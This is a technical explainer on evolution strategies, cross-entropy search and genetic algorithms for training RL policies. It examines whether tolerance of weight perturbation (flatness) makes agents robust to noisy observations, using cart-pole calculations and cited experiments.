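# Evolved Policies and Noisy Observations: Why Population-Based Search Often Fails to Give Robust Agents, and What Added Noise Can Do

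## How population-based policy search works, and where noise enters

Population-based policy search is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays video games, by trial and error. The agent's policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. The network's output for a given observation depends on its weights, which are numbers, sometimes millions of them. The search makes many randomly altered copies of the weights, runs the agent with each copy, scores the results and uses the scores to choose the next weights to alter. Evolution strategies, the cross-entropy method and genetic algorithms are all methods of this kind.

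These methods rely on randomness to search, but randomness also causes problems because sensors misread, motors slip and scores depend on luck. "Noise" can refer to any of this randomness, so a claim that a policy copes with noise means little unless it specifies which kind.

### The cart-pole task

The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation for a library of test problems, describes a standard small problem that has all the parts. An unpowered hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright. At every time step, the agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force. Each step earns a reward of 1.

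One run of the task is an episode. It starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in an older version). The return is the total reward over the episode, which in cart-pole is the number of steps the agent lasted.

A policy for this task can be very small. Li (2020), in *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, used four weights θ, one for each observed number. The policy multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and pushes the cart right if the sum is positive or left if it is negative. With invented weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, for example, the policy ignores the cart's own motion and position and adds the pole's angle to half its angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.04 radians to the right and is swinging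 back to the left at 0.1 radians per second, the sum is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, and the policy pushes the cart left. If the sensor had reported an angle of 0.06 instead, the sum would have been +0.01, and the policy would have pushed the cart right.

### Three ways to search

The evolution strategy that most later work builds on comes from OpenAI, where Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. It keeps one set of weights, θ, as its centre. In each round it draws n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, with one entry per weight, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It builds n copies with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ, the mutation size, sets how far the copies stray from the centre. Each copy runs for one episode and earns a return Fᵢ. Then the centre moves:

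θ_new = θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here α is a learning rate. The sum multiplies each perturbation by its return, so the centre moves towards perturbations with higher returns. For example, suppose a policy has a single weight, θ = 1, with σ = 0.1 and perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1. The copy at 1.1 gets a return of 120 and the copy at 0.9 gets 80, so the sum is 120 − 80 = 40. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 200, and multiplying by α = 0.0005 gives 0.1, which moves the centre to 1.1.

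Salimans and colleagues always tested perturbations in such mirrored pairs. They also replaced the raw returns with ranks, so that one outlier episode could not move the centre too far, and they kept σ fixed because they had seen no benefit from adapting it. The method runs well across many computers. Each worker, a process that runs its own episodes, can reconstruct the others' perturbations from shared random seeds, so the workers need to exchange only one number per episode. With 1,440 workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes.

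The update moves θ to increase the average return of the whole cloud of copies, E[F(θ + σε)], which may peak at a different point from the return of the centre. Because σ is fixed, the cloud cannot shrink to fit a narrow peak, which is why Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, expected the method to favour weights that tolerate perturbation.

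In the cross-entropy method the cloud can shrink. Stulp and Sigaud (2012), in *Path Integral Policy Improvement with Covariance Matrix Adaptation*, set out one round of it. Draw K weight vectors θₖ from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix C, which records how widely each weight varies and which weights vary together. Score them, sort them and keep the best Kₑ, the elite. Then refit the Gaussian to the elite alone:

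μ_new = (1 / Kₑ) · Σₖ θₖ

C_new = (1 / Kₑ) · Σₖ (θₖ − μ)(θₖ − μ)ᵀ

Both sums include only the elite members and weight them equally, whereas the basic evolution strategy weights every copy in proportion to its return. In Stulp and Sigaud's two-dimensional illustration, the cost of a point is its distance from the origin, and the search starts at (8, 8) with a variance of 9 in each direction. After one round with ten samples and five elites, the centre is at (7.2, 6.4) and the variances are 3.2 and 8.0.

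The search can narrow too soon. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tracked the method on a small problem with 500 samples and 50 elites per round. The spread collapsed, and the search settled on a suboptimal policy. Adding a constant variance of 0.05 in every direction at each round, a remedy from earlier work by Szita and Lőrincz, let the search reach the optimum from all three starting points. *CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018) let the added variance decay during the search. It also kept only the diagonal of C, one variance per weight, because the full matrix becomes unmanageable for all but small networks.

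A genetic algorithm has no centre. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately plain one to evolve Atari-playing networks with over four million weights. Each generation holds N policies, about a thousand in their Atari runs. The T highest scorers become parents. To make a child, the algorithm picks a parent at random and adds Gaussian noise to all its weights:

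θ′ = θ + σε

It does this N − 1 times and fills the last place with an unaltered copy of the best policy so far, a device with the name of elitism. One lucky episode can put the wrong policy on top, so Such and colleagues ran each generation's ten best for 30 further episodes and gave the elite place to the one with the highest mean. They left out crossover, the mixing of two parents. Li's version has it: for parents θ⁽ⁱ⁾ and θ⁽ʲ⁾, the k-th weight of the child is

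θ′[k] = b · θ⁽ⁱ⁾[k] + (1 − b) · θ⁽ʲ⁾[k] + noise

where b is 0 or 1 on the toss of a coin.

### Which agent comes out

All three methods work with hundreds or thousands of policies, but the user needs only one at the end. An evolution strategy normally outputs the centre policy, which may never have run during the search because the update uses only the returns of the altered copies. A genetic algorithm normally outputs its best individual, which has run and scored well, at least in the episodes used to select it.

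Papers differ in what the cross-entropy method returns, so readers have to check each one to know what its result describes. *Learning Neural Search Policies for Classical Planning* (2019), which trained a policy to steer a planning program, returned the final mean. *Follow the Winners* (2026) gives a general version of the method that returns the fitted distribution and leaves open which member to choose. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) returns the best sample in the last elite set, though its samples are plans of control inputs, not policy weights. Li kept track of the best policy so far, whichever algorithm was running.

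The choice matters because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winning policy is. Suppose a hundred policies all have a true average return of 100, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 20. The best score will be around 150, even though the policy that earned it is no better than the others. Testing that policy on fresh episodes corrects the number but doesn't improve the choice. Such and colleagues averaged 200 fresh episodes for each run's final figure. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, reported the centre of the population even for their genetic algorithm, partly to avoid this bias. But when the members of a population solve a task in different ways, or solve different tasks, averaging their weights may produce a policy that solves none.

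### Where noise enters

*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists six sources of randomness that can affect an agent: the dynamics, starting state, weights, reward, observations and actions. For population-based search, it helps to broaden reward noise to score noise, which is any random error in a policy's measured return, and to add randomness in the search's own update to the list.

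| Where | Example in cart-pole | When the draw happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One of the policy's four weights shifts | Once, before the episode | The whole episode |
| Observations | The sensor misreads the pole's angle | Afresh at every step | One step |
| Actions | The push is weaker than the command | Afresh at every step | One step |
| Dynamics | A gust hits the pole, or the pole is longer than usual | Every step for the gust, once per episode for the pole | One step, or the whole episode |
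| Starting state | The four initial values differ | Once, at the start | An instant, though the episode grows out of it |
| Measured score | An easy start inflates the return | Once per scoring | Until the search scores that policy again |
| Update | Chance decides which perturbations the search tries | Once per generation | Later generations inherit the effect |

The last column gives how long each disturbance lasts, but its effects can last longer, since one wrong push changes the pole's position from then on. The durations are also conventions, and experimenters depart from them. Stulp and Sigaud describe a relative of the cross-entropy method that can either redraw its weight perturbation at every time step or draw it once and hold it for the whole trial. Observation errors can also persist. Nisioti and colleagues add the same random vector to every observation throughout a task, which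 is more like a badly mounted sensor than a jittery one.

One of the main differences between evolution strategies and policy gradient methods, the more common way to train such agents, is how long each random change lasts. A policy gradient method explores by randomising the action at each step, while an evolution strategy randomises the weights once per episode. Salimans and colleagues point out that the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, because every step adds its own random choice, while the corresponding term for an evolution strategy does not depend on the length of the episode.

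Observation noise also needs a scale, since an error of 0.1 may be large for an angle but small for a velocity. Li ran a random agent on cart-pole, recorded how much each of the four observed numbers varied, and made the noise on each proportional to that variation. A parameter β sets the overall level, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (noise as large as the variation itself). Definitions also differ in whether the noise affects the reward. In the formula that Flageat and colleagues give, the noisy observation enters the reward, so the measured return is inaccurate too. This doesn't affect cart-pole, where each step earns 1 regardless of the observation, but it does affect a robot whose reward depends on its measured speed.

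In optimisation, an "observation" is the score returned by a trial, and papers in that field often use "observation noise" to mean noise in that score. A theorem about an evolution strategy under "observation noise" may therefore have nothing to do with an agent's sensors.

The amount of noise in a score can also differ between policies. Flageat and colleagues distinguish environments where every policy's returns vary equally, as when a faulty meter adds random error to the reward, from environments where the variation depends on the policy. Random starting states create the second kind, since one policy may recover from a bad start that makes another fail.

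### The robustness ratio

To compare how much different policies suffer from a disturbance, one can divide:

robustness ratio = return under the stated disturbance ÷ return without it

Both returns belong to the same policy, and both should be averages over many episodes. A ratio of 1 means that the disturbance did not reduce the return, and 0.5 means that it halved the return. Li instead divides by the return under the noise used in training. The two definitions agree for a policy trained without noise. They differ for a policy trained with noise, because Li's ratio is exactly 1 when the test noise matches the training noise, however much better the policy might do with clean sensors.

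A ratio can also mislead about which policy to use. In an invented cart-pole example, policy A lasts 200 steps with clean observations and 120 with noisy ones, a ratio of 0.6, while policy B lasts 100 and 90, a ratio of 0.9. B is far more robust by this measure, but A still keeps the pole up 30 steps longer under noise. At the extreme, a policy that always pushes right drops the pole almost at once but has a perfect ratio under observation noise, because it never uses the observations. Such policies do occur in practice. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to take one action regardless of the input, and fixed this by changing how the network normalised its signals.

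The ratio also makes sense only when a return of zero is meaningful. This is true of cart-pole, but many robot tasks subtract penalties for wasted energy or hard impacts, so their returns can be near zero or negative. In those tasks, adding a constant to the reward would change every ratio without changing any policy's behaviour, so it is safer to compare the two returns directly.

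## Why perturbing the weights was expected to give robust agents

An evolution strategy moves its centre using only the scores of the altered copies, so a good centre doesn't help the search if most of its copies fail. The search should therefore end at weights with flatness, meaning that the return stays high when the weights change slightly in any direction. Stanley and Clune (2017) presented this idea to a wide audience on behalf of Uber AI Labs in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*. They wrote that gradient methods improve a single policy, while an evolution strategy improves a cloud of policies in weight space and so gains a robustness that gradient methods lack. When they randomly changed the weights of simulated walkers of equal quality, the walkers trained by a gradient method became much less steady than the evolved ones.

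### What the average over copies rewards

The search climbs the average return of the cloud, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], which Salimans and colleagues describe as a Gaussian-blurred version of the return F. J(θ) averages the returns of weights around θ, and a larger σ widens the neighbourhood. In a close counterpart from population genetics, a population with Gaussian variation climbs a fitness landscape smoothed by its own spread. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) traces this result to Russell Lande's work in the 1970s. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) maximises the same average as J, and researchers now apply such methods to language models with billions of weights.

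A Taylor expansion gives the effect of the blur. For a small perturbation,

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ εᵀ∇F(θ) + (σ²/2) εᵀH(θ)ε

where ∇F contains the slope of the return along each weight and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now average over ε. Its entries have mean 0, so the slope term vanishes. They are also independent with variance 1, so of the curvature term only the diagonal of H remains. The sum of that diagonal is the trace, and

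J(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) · Tr H(θ)

At a peak of the return, the curvature along every weight is zero or negative, so the second term lowers J, and lowers it more at sharper peaks. The effect adds up over all the weights, so in a network with 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, an average curvature of only −1 per weight lowers J by about 33 points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, asked whether this type of search ends up at flat solutions. They minimise a loss, so the signs are reversed, and each step uses one mirrored pair of perturbations. Their simplest example has two vectors, y and z, and the loss (yᵀz − 1)²/2. Any pair with yᵀz = 1 gives zero loss, but the trace of the Hessian there is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖², so a solution with one long and one short vector is sharper than a balanced one. With vectors of 100 entries, ordinary gradient descent left the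 trace almost unchanged. Random search reduced the trace with a perturbation size of 0.1, but not with a vanishing perturbation size.

They also prove that the search reaches approximately flat minima when the loss is smooth and convex. The bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, so it is useless for predicting how many steps a large network needs. The return of a neural-network policy is also not convex. The proof is therefore better read as confirmation that the mechanism exists than as a guarantee about trained agents.

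### A sharp peak against a broad one

With a single weight, the average can be worked out exactly. Suppose that the return near some value c forms a Gaussian peak of height h and width w:

F(θ) = h · exp(−(θ − c)² / 2w²)

Averaging this over perturbations of size σ gives, at the centre of the peak,

J(c) = hw / √(w² + σ²)

Suppose one peak is sharp, with h = 10 and w = 0.01, and another is lower and broader, with h = 8 and w = 0.05. A method that compares policies only by their own return would always choose the sharp peak.

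| Mutation size σ | J at the sharp peak | J at the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.0077 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.02 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Which peak the evolution strategy favors thus depends on σ. With tiny perturbations it behaves like a gradient method and favors the sharp peak, while above about σ = 0.0077 it favors the broad one. The trace formula is accurate only while σ is small compared with w. At σ = 0.02 it gives the sharp peak a value of 10 − 20 = −10, although no point on the peak has a negative return.

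Whether σ counts as small depends on the size of the network, since each sensitive weight contributes a factor of w/√(w² + σ²). If 1,000 weights all had a width w of 0.05, even σ = 0.002 would cut the value of the broad peak from 8 to 3.6.

J can also rise without any improvement in the policy. If all the weights in a network grow, a perturbation of fixed size becomes relatively smaller and does less harm. Salimans and colleagues applied weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, to keep them from growing very large compared with the perturbations.

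### Where a wide search helps and where it hurts

Lehman and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with a finite-difference method on five landscapes they designed, each with two variables. The finite-difference method estimates the slope by changing each variable slightly, then moves uphill.

| Landscape | Evolution strategy | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill with its summit cut down to zero | σ = 0.16: the centre settles in the hole. σ = 0.04: it shifts until the cloud avoids the hole. σ = 0.002: it stops at the rim | Stops at the rim |
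| Narrowing Path: a ridge that rises as it gets thinner | σ = 0.12: stalls partway. Smaller σ: gets further | Follows the whole path |
| Fleeting Peaks: a slope with small peaks along it | σ = 0.16: passes them and reaches the top. σ = 0.048: hops between them and sticks on the last. σ = 0.002: sticks on the first | Gets stuck |
| Gradient Gap: a slope broken by a strip of zero return | σ = 0.18: crosses the strip | Stops before it |
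| Gradient Cliff: the same slope with nothing beyond the strip | σ = 0.18: stays on high ground | Stops before it |

Adding momentum to the finite-difference method, so that it keeps moving in directions that worked earlier, also carries it across the gap, but it carries it over the cliff as well. The evolution strategy crosses only when some of its copies have landed on the far side and scored well there.

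The donut is a problem for anyone who wants a single agent. Most of the copies land on the ring and score well, so J is high, but the user gets the policy at the centre, where the return is lowest. The narrowing path poses a more ordinary problem, since a wide search cannot reach the better policies further along it.

### The Humanoid test

To test whether any of this holds in a large network, Lehman and colleagues used Humanoid Locomotion, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run fast without wasting energy. The policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. They trained it with the evolution strategy, the genetic algorithm used by Such and colleagues, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method. They included TRPO, which never perturbs weights at random, to check whether following the gradient of the return alone would give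 the same tolerance.

The comparison used policies of equal quality, taken from the point in each run where the return averaged about 6,000, which counts as a competent gait. That point was iteration 100 for the evolution strategy, generation 1,000 for the genetic algorithm and iteration 350 for TRPO. Ten independently trained models were tested for each method. Each model's return was first averaged over 1,000 episodes. Then 1,000 perturbed copies of the model were made, and each copy's return was averaged over 100 episodes. The score was the robustness ratio under parameter noise, calculated using the median return of the copies.

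With noise of σ = 0.02, the evolution strategy's models were significantly more robust than those from the genetic algorithm or TRPO. The genetic algorithm had trained with a much smaller mutation size, 0.00224, so its models were also tested with noise of that size, but they were still less robust than the evolution strategy's models were at σ = 0.02. TRPO's models were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's at both noise sizes.

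This is good evidence for the narrow claim. Nobody had tuned σ for robustness, since Salimans and colleagues had chosen the value of 0.02 for performance. But the evolution strategy was tested with the same noise it had trained on, and the test covered only one task and one network. The noise also had the same absolute size for every model, which favours a method that ends with larger weights.

TRPO's second place is harder to explain. It shows that a method can reach moderately flat regions without perturbing weights, but Lehman and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

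They were also cautious about the wider claim. They wrote that policies in such regions might be "also robust to other kinds of noise, such as domain noise", meaning noise in the environment rather than in the weights, but that "at present it remains a topic for future investigation". The Humanoid test did not measure this wider robustness, and a later comparison on Atari games is evidence against it.

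### Why a population is not enough

The genetic algorithm also tests thousands of randomly altered networks, with the same kind of Gaussian mutation, yet its policies were the most fragile of the three. This is because the two methods use scores differently. In the evolution strategy, the returns of the altered copies move the centre, so the search disfavours a centre whose copies fail. The genetic algorithm ranks each individual only by the score of its own weights. A parent keeps its rank even if nearly all its children fail, and elitism carries the best policy unaltered into the next generation. A policy on the sharp peak of the earlier example would score 10 in every generation and stay ahead of any policy on the broad peak. The extra episodes that Such and colleagues ran for the top candidates retest the same weights, not neighbouring ones.

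A genetic algorithm can favour flat regions under other rules. Lehman and colleagues point to older work on digital organisms, which found that high mutation rates favour flatter peaks when no individual survives unaltered, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives the calculation for a Gaussian peak when individuals produce offspring in proportion to their fitness and every offspring receives a Gaussian mutation. The population settles into a cloud around the peak, and mutation lowers average fitness more on a narrow peak because more offspring land where fitness is low. For the two peaks above, with σ = 0.02, the growth factor is about 4.1 on the sharp peak and 6.6 on the broad one, so the broad peak's population would take over. Elitism removes this pressure because it copies the best individual unchanged.

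Mutation size also matters. The genetic algorithm could not use σ = 0.02 on the Humanoid task because such mutations too rarely preserved or improved performance, and evolution became unstable. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the general reason in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*: a random change to thousands or millions of weights at once is likely to break what the network already does. The genetic algorithm therefore had to use mutations about nine times smaller, so its policies were never exposed to the larger ones.

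An experiment by Nisioti and colleagues isolates one reason the evolution strategy could use them. They built a landscape with 128 variables, two of which carried a few broad peaks, and added a ripple along k of the variables, so that a random step lost some score in each rippled direction. With a shallow ripple, the genetic algorithm ended on the target peak in all 24 runs for k up to 16 and in none from k = 32 upwards, while the evolution strategy reached it in every run, even at k = 128. The genetic algorithm needs at least one child that beats its parent, and when the losses add up over many directions, even the best child is worse. The evolution strategy only compares the copies with one another. They all lose roughly the same amount, so their ranking still shows which direction raises the score. With a ripple four times as deep, however, the evolution strategy failed in every run from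 k = 64 upwards.

### Measuring the width of a neighbourhood

The same paper, from October 2026, contains the most thorough test of the flatness claim so far. Nisioti and colleagues studied agents whose task changes repeatedly, to find out how far a policy's weights could move before it could no longer perform the task it had just learned. Their main gradient-based comparison was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method.

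They define a policy's neighbourhood as the region around it in which altered copies still solve the task. To measure it, they take the centre policy at the end of a task and add random Gaussian noise to each block of weights, scaled to a fraction r of the block's length. For example, if the weights in one layer form a vector of length 10, r = 0.1 moves them a distance of 1. They test 64 such copies at each of eight values of r, from 0.001 to 3. The neighbourhood width is the r at which half the copies no longer solve the task.

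A copy solves a task if its return is at least halfway from an untrained network's return to the best method's. The measure includes only policies that solve their own task. Nearly everything around a failing policy also fails, so including failing policies could make a plateau of failure look like a very wide neighbourhood.

Scaling the noise to the weights deals with the objection about large weights. In a network of rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input unchanged, one can enlarge one layer's weights and shrink the next layer's without changing the network's output. With noise of a fixed size, the two versions would get different scores.

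Across thirteen settings, the median width was 3.9 times PPO's for the evolution strategy and 2.3 times for the genetic algorithm. The medians conceal a large spread between environments:

| Environment | Evolution strategy, width relative to PPO | Genetic algorithm, width relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) | 2.7 | 0.32 |
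| MiniGrid (finding a goal in a room) | 5.6 | 2.3 |

The evolution strategy was significantly wider than PPO in all four. Its median lead varied between 2.2 and 5.7 as the thresholds in the definition changed, but it never disappeared. The choice of random directions did not put PPO at a disadvantage either. When PPO's policies were moved along the path PPO took in learning the next task, they lost the old task in half the moves at about the same distance as they did in random moves.

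The evolution strategy's lead is much smaller on two larger problems. Their networks use tanh units, which cannot be rescaled in that way, so the researchers gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, as in the Humanoid test. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a network of 19,590 weights, is the closer of the two to that test. With noise of 0.03, the evolution strategy was 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as PPO, judging by how much the noise changed the policy's actions. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles played from pixels by a network of 1.1 million weights, the researchers measured the return itself. Noise of 0.02, the size used to train the evolution strategy, made 6% of its copies fail a previously solved level, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the genetic algorithm.

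Even that tie makes the evolution strategy look better than it was. Its weights on Kinetix had a typical size of 3.1, compared with 0.12 for PPO, so the same noise was under 1% of a typical weight for the evolution strategy and about 17% for PPO. The very large widths therefore come from small control problems, and no result here shows that the advantage found in 2018 carries over to networks with a million weights.

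### Spread is not tolerance

On Humanoid, the genetic algorithm produced less tolerant policies than TRPO, but here it beat PPO in three of four environments. Differences between the set-ups may explain the contrast. On the three classic control tasks (cart-pole, Acrobot and MountainCar), the networks had about 400 weights, and the genetic algorithm could start from a mutation size of 0.5, five times that of the evolution strategy. Nisioti and colleagues also tested the mean of the population, which can lie deeper inside a good region than any single member.

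MountainCar is an exception, but its cause supports the general account. On that task, the members of the population tended to drift apart until their mean could not solve the task, so the researchers added a rule that shrinks the mutation size whenever the mean falls behind. In all forty runs, the mutation size was at its minimum of 0.00001 for the second half of training. The members of the population were by then nearly identical, so selection no longer tested weights at a meaningful distance, and the neighbourhood ended up a third as wide as PPO's.

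A large spread does not by itself make the centre tolerant. On cart-pole and Acrobot, members of the genetic algorithm's population differed by 2.7 to 3.9 per weight, against about 0.1 for the evolution strategy, but the genetic algorithm's neighbourhoods were narrower. Nisioti and colleagues attribute both facts to the way the genetic algorithm keeps its best individuals and mutates them, whereas the evolution strategy averages its copies into one centre. In a two-dimensional example, they alternated two tasks whose peaks overlapped on a small plateau. The genetic algorithm found the plateau but ended there in only 1 run of 24, because all policies on the plateau score the same and selection therefore does not keep the population there. With a mutation size of 0.01 instead of 0.05, it stayed in 21 runs. The evolution strategy also stayed on the plateau, until its σ reached the plateau's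 width and its copies began to land on the slopes outside.

The population's spread helps instead when a task changes abruptly, because a distant member may already solve the new version. This is how the genetic algorithm relearned reversed controls on Acrobot and MountainCar, while the evolution strategy stayed stuck on one arrangement of the controls.

Favoring broad optima has drawbacks in the full experiments as well as in the toy ones. On HalfCheetah, where good gaits are finely tuned, the gradient-based methods reached higher returns than either evolutionary method, even when the task never changed. The mutation size σ is also hard to set. On the classic control tasks and MiniGrid, the evolution strategy learned only at the chosen σ and at three times that value. At ten times the chosen σ, its performance collapsed on every task, and at smaller values it mostly stayed at the level of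 an untrained network.

### A fixed error in the observations

Nisioti and colleagues added a fixed random vector to every observation, and changing this vector was one of the ways they varied the task. After each switch, they measured zero-shot transfer, which is the return before any retraining.

The evolution strategy had the highest transfer in ten of fourteen settings, and in eight of them it was significantly above every gradient-based method. The settings include changed physics and reversed actions, so these counts are not about observations alone. The paper has separate scores for two alternating offsets, where 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best result on a task just learned. On cart-pole, policies from the evolution strategy scored 0.60 on the earlier offset after training on the other, while two versions of PPO scored 0.40 and 0.49. On HalfCheetah, the evolution strategy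 scored 0.39 and the two versions of PPO scored 0.15 and 0.20.

So wider neighbourhoods came with better, though far from complete, tolerance of a shifted sensor. In these two cases, the agents had already trained on both alternating offsets, which the researchers had chosen to be small enough for a single policy to cope with both. In the longer sequences on cart-pole, the offsets had a standard deviation of 1, while an episode ends when the pole leans by 0.21 radians, so a typical offset exceeds the whole range of angles the policy has to handle.

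A fixed offset is also the observation error most likely to reward flatness, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. The first layer of a network multiplies the observation x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, the bias. If every observation contains the same error d, the layer computes

W(x + d) + b = Wx + (b + Wd)

which is what it would compute from correct observations with a different bias. The bias is one of the weights that the search perturbs. To the network, then, a constant sensor error is a change of weights, and a policy with a wide neighbourhood can absorb it as long as Wd is small enough. An error that changes at every time step does not correspond to any fixed change of the bias.

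## Why tolerance of changed weights need not carry over to noisy observations

A policy's action depends on both its weights and its observation, so an error in either can change it. For small errors, the size of the change depends on a Jacobian, which is a matrix of first derivatives. Let D_θ contain the rate at which each part of the action changes with each weight, and D_s the rate at which it changes with each observed number. Suppose the weights shift by σε and the observation is wrong by τη, where the entries of η, like those of ε, are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The action then moves by about

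σ D_θ ε + τ D_s η

An evolution strategy that trains with accurate sensors tests only the σ term. The policies it evaluates have altered weights but never act on a wrong observation, so a large D_s is not directly penalized. Tolerance of changed weights therefore carries over only if whatever limits the harm from changed weights, through D_θ, also limits the harm from wrong observations, through D_s.

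### A policy with two weights

The linear cart-pole policy, which pushes right or left according to the sign of the weighted sum θ·s, is simple enough to work out exactly. With noise on the weights, the sum becomes

(θ + σε)·s = θ·s + σ(ε·s)

The term ε·s adds up independent Gaussian draws, each multiplied by one of the observed numbers, so its standard deviation is ‖s‖, the length of the observation vector. The push flips if this noise carries the sum past zero, which happens with probability

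Φ(−|θ·s| / (σ‖s‖))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. With noise on the observation, θ and s swap roles. The sum becomes θ·s + τ(θ·η), and the push flips with probability

Φ(−|θ·s| / (τ‖θ‖))

So weight noise has a larger effect when the observation vector is long, and observation noise has a larger effect when the weight vector is long. The table shows the calculation for invented policies with two weights and two observed numbers.

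| Weights θ | Observation s | Flips under weight noise, σ = 5 | Flips under observation noise, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (9, 12) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| (3, 4) | (0.06, 0.08) | 15.9% | 46.0% |
| (5, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 27.4% | 27.4% |

In the top row, θ·s = 5, ‖s‖ = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 5, so both formulas give Φ(−1). Tripling the weights to (9, 12) doesn't change the policy, because the sum keeps its sign for every observation. Weight noise of the same absolute size then flips the push about a hundred times less often. Observation noise flips it just as often as before, because the larger weights magnify the sensor's error along with the signal.

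Weight growth can raise the average return of the cloud without improving the policy. Since only the sign of the sum matters, F(cθ + σε) = F(θ + (σ/c)ε) for any positive c, so multiplying the weights by c has the same effect as dividing σ by c.

The weight decay that Salimans and colleagues used counteracts this growth, but not every study uses it. *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (2022), which evolved controllers for several small tasks, set weight decay to zero in all but Mountain Car. There it was used to separate individuals that all scored the same, not to limit growth. This growth may also explain why the evolution strategy's weights in the Kinetix experiment were about 26 times the size of PPO's.

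A weight can also grow large without affecting returns. If the second observed number is always 0 during training, like a pixel that stays black, changing its weight has no effect on any return. Its updates are then random, and without weight decay the weight drifts. For example, with s = (1, 0) and θ = (3, 40), weight noise of σ = 1 flips the push 0.13% of the time, whatever the second weight is. Observation noise of τ = 0.5 on both inputs flips it 44% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the second weight were 0.

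### Scaling the noise to the weights

There is a good reply to this example, which is that it measures weight noise badly. Noise of 5 is enormous for weights of 3 and 4 but moderate for weights of 9 and 12. If σ grows with the weights, so that σ = r‖θ‖, the two flip probabilities become

weight noise: Φ(−|cos α| / r)

observation noise: Φ(−|cos α| · ‖s‖ / τ)

where α is the angle between the weight vector and the observation vector. Both probabilities now depend on the same angle, and making it smaller reduces both. The policy with weights (5, 0) is worse than (3, 4) on both counts because it points further away from the observation. The stray weight of 40 no longer goes unnoticed either, since it lengthens θ and so increases the noise on every weight.

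Nisioti and colleagues used noise scaled in this way to measure neighbourhood widths on small control problems, so their results are better evidence about observation noise than the Humanoid test is. But the scaling applies only to the measurement, not to the search, and an evolution strategy with a fixed σ still favours larger weights.

The size of the observation also appears only in the formula for observation noise. In the third row of the table, s is a tenth as long but points in the same direction. Weight noise flips the push as often as before, but observation noise now flips it nearly half the time. This matters for cart-pole, because a policy that balances well keeps all four observed numbers near zero.

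### What flatness limits in a deep network

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, extended the reply to deep networks. They start from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is g xᵀ, whose size is ‖g‖‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, whose size is at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖. Combining the two gives

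‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖first-layer weight gradient‖

A network whose output barely reacts to changes in its first-layer weights therefore cannot react strongly to changes in its input, unless W₁ is large or x is small. For the linear policy, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Ma and Ying also trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, both sets of small images, and found that the two gradients were strongly correlated across solutions.

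Flatness in the weights is related to smoothness in the input, but the factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ contains the same two quantities that separated weight noise from observation noise in the linear case. A bias helps when x is small, because it acts as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. But the inequality does not prevent W₁ from growing. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) reworks the argument so that rescaled versions of the same network count as the same.

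Ma and Ying's result is about supervised learning, and their step from flatness to small weight gradients does not apply to returns. For a network that fits every training example exactly under squared error, the trace of the Hessian equals the mean squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, so the output of a flat solution is insensitive to its weights. But changing a policy's weights can change its actions a great deal without changing its return, as long as the new actions earn the same reward.

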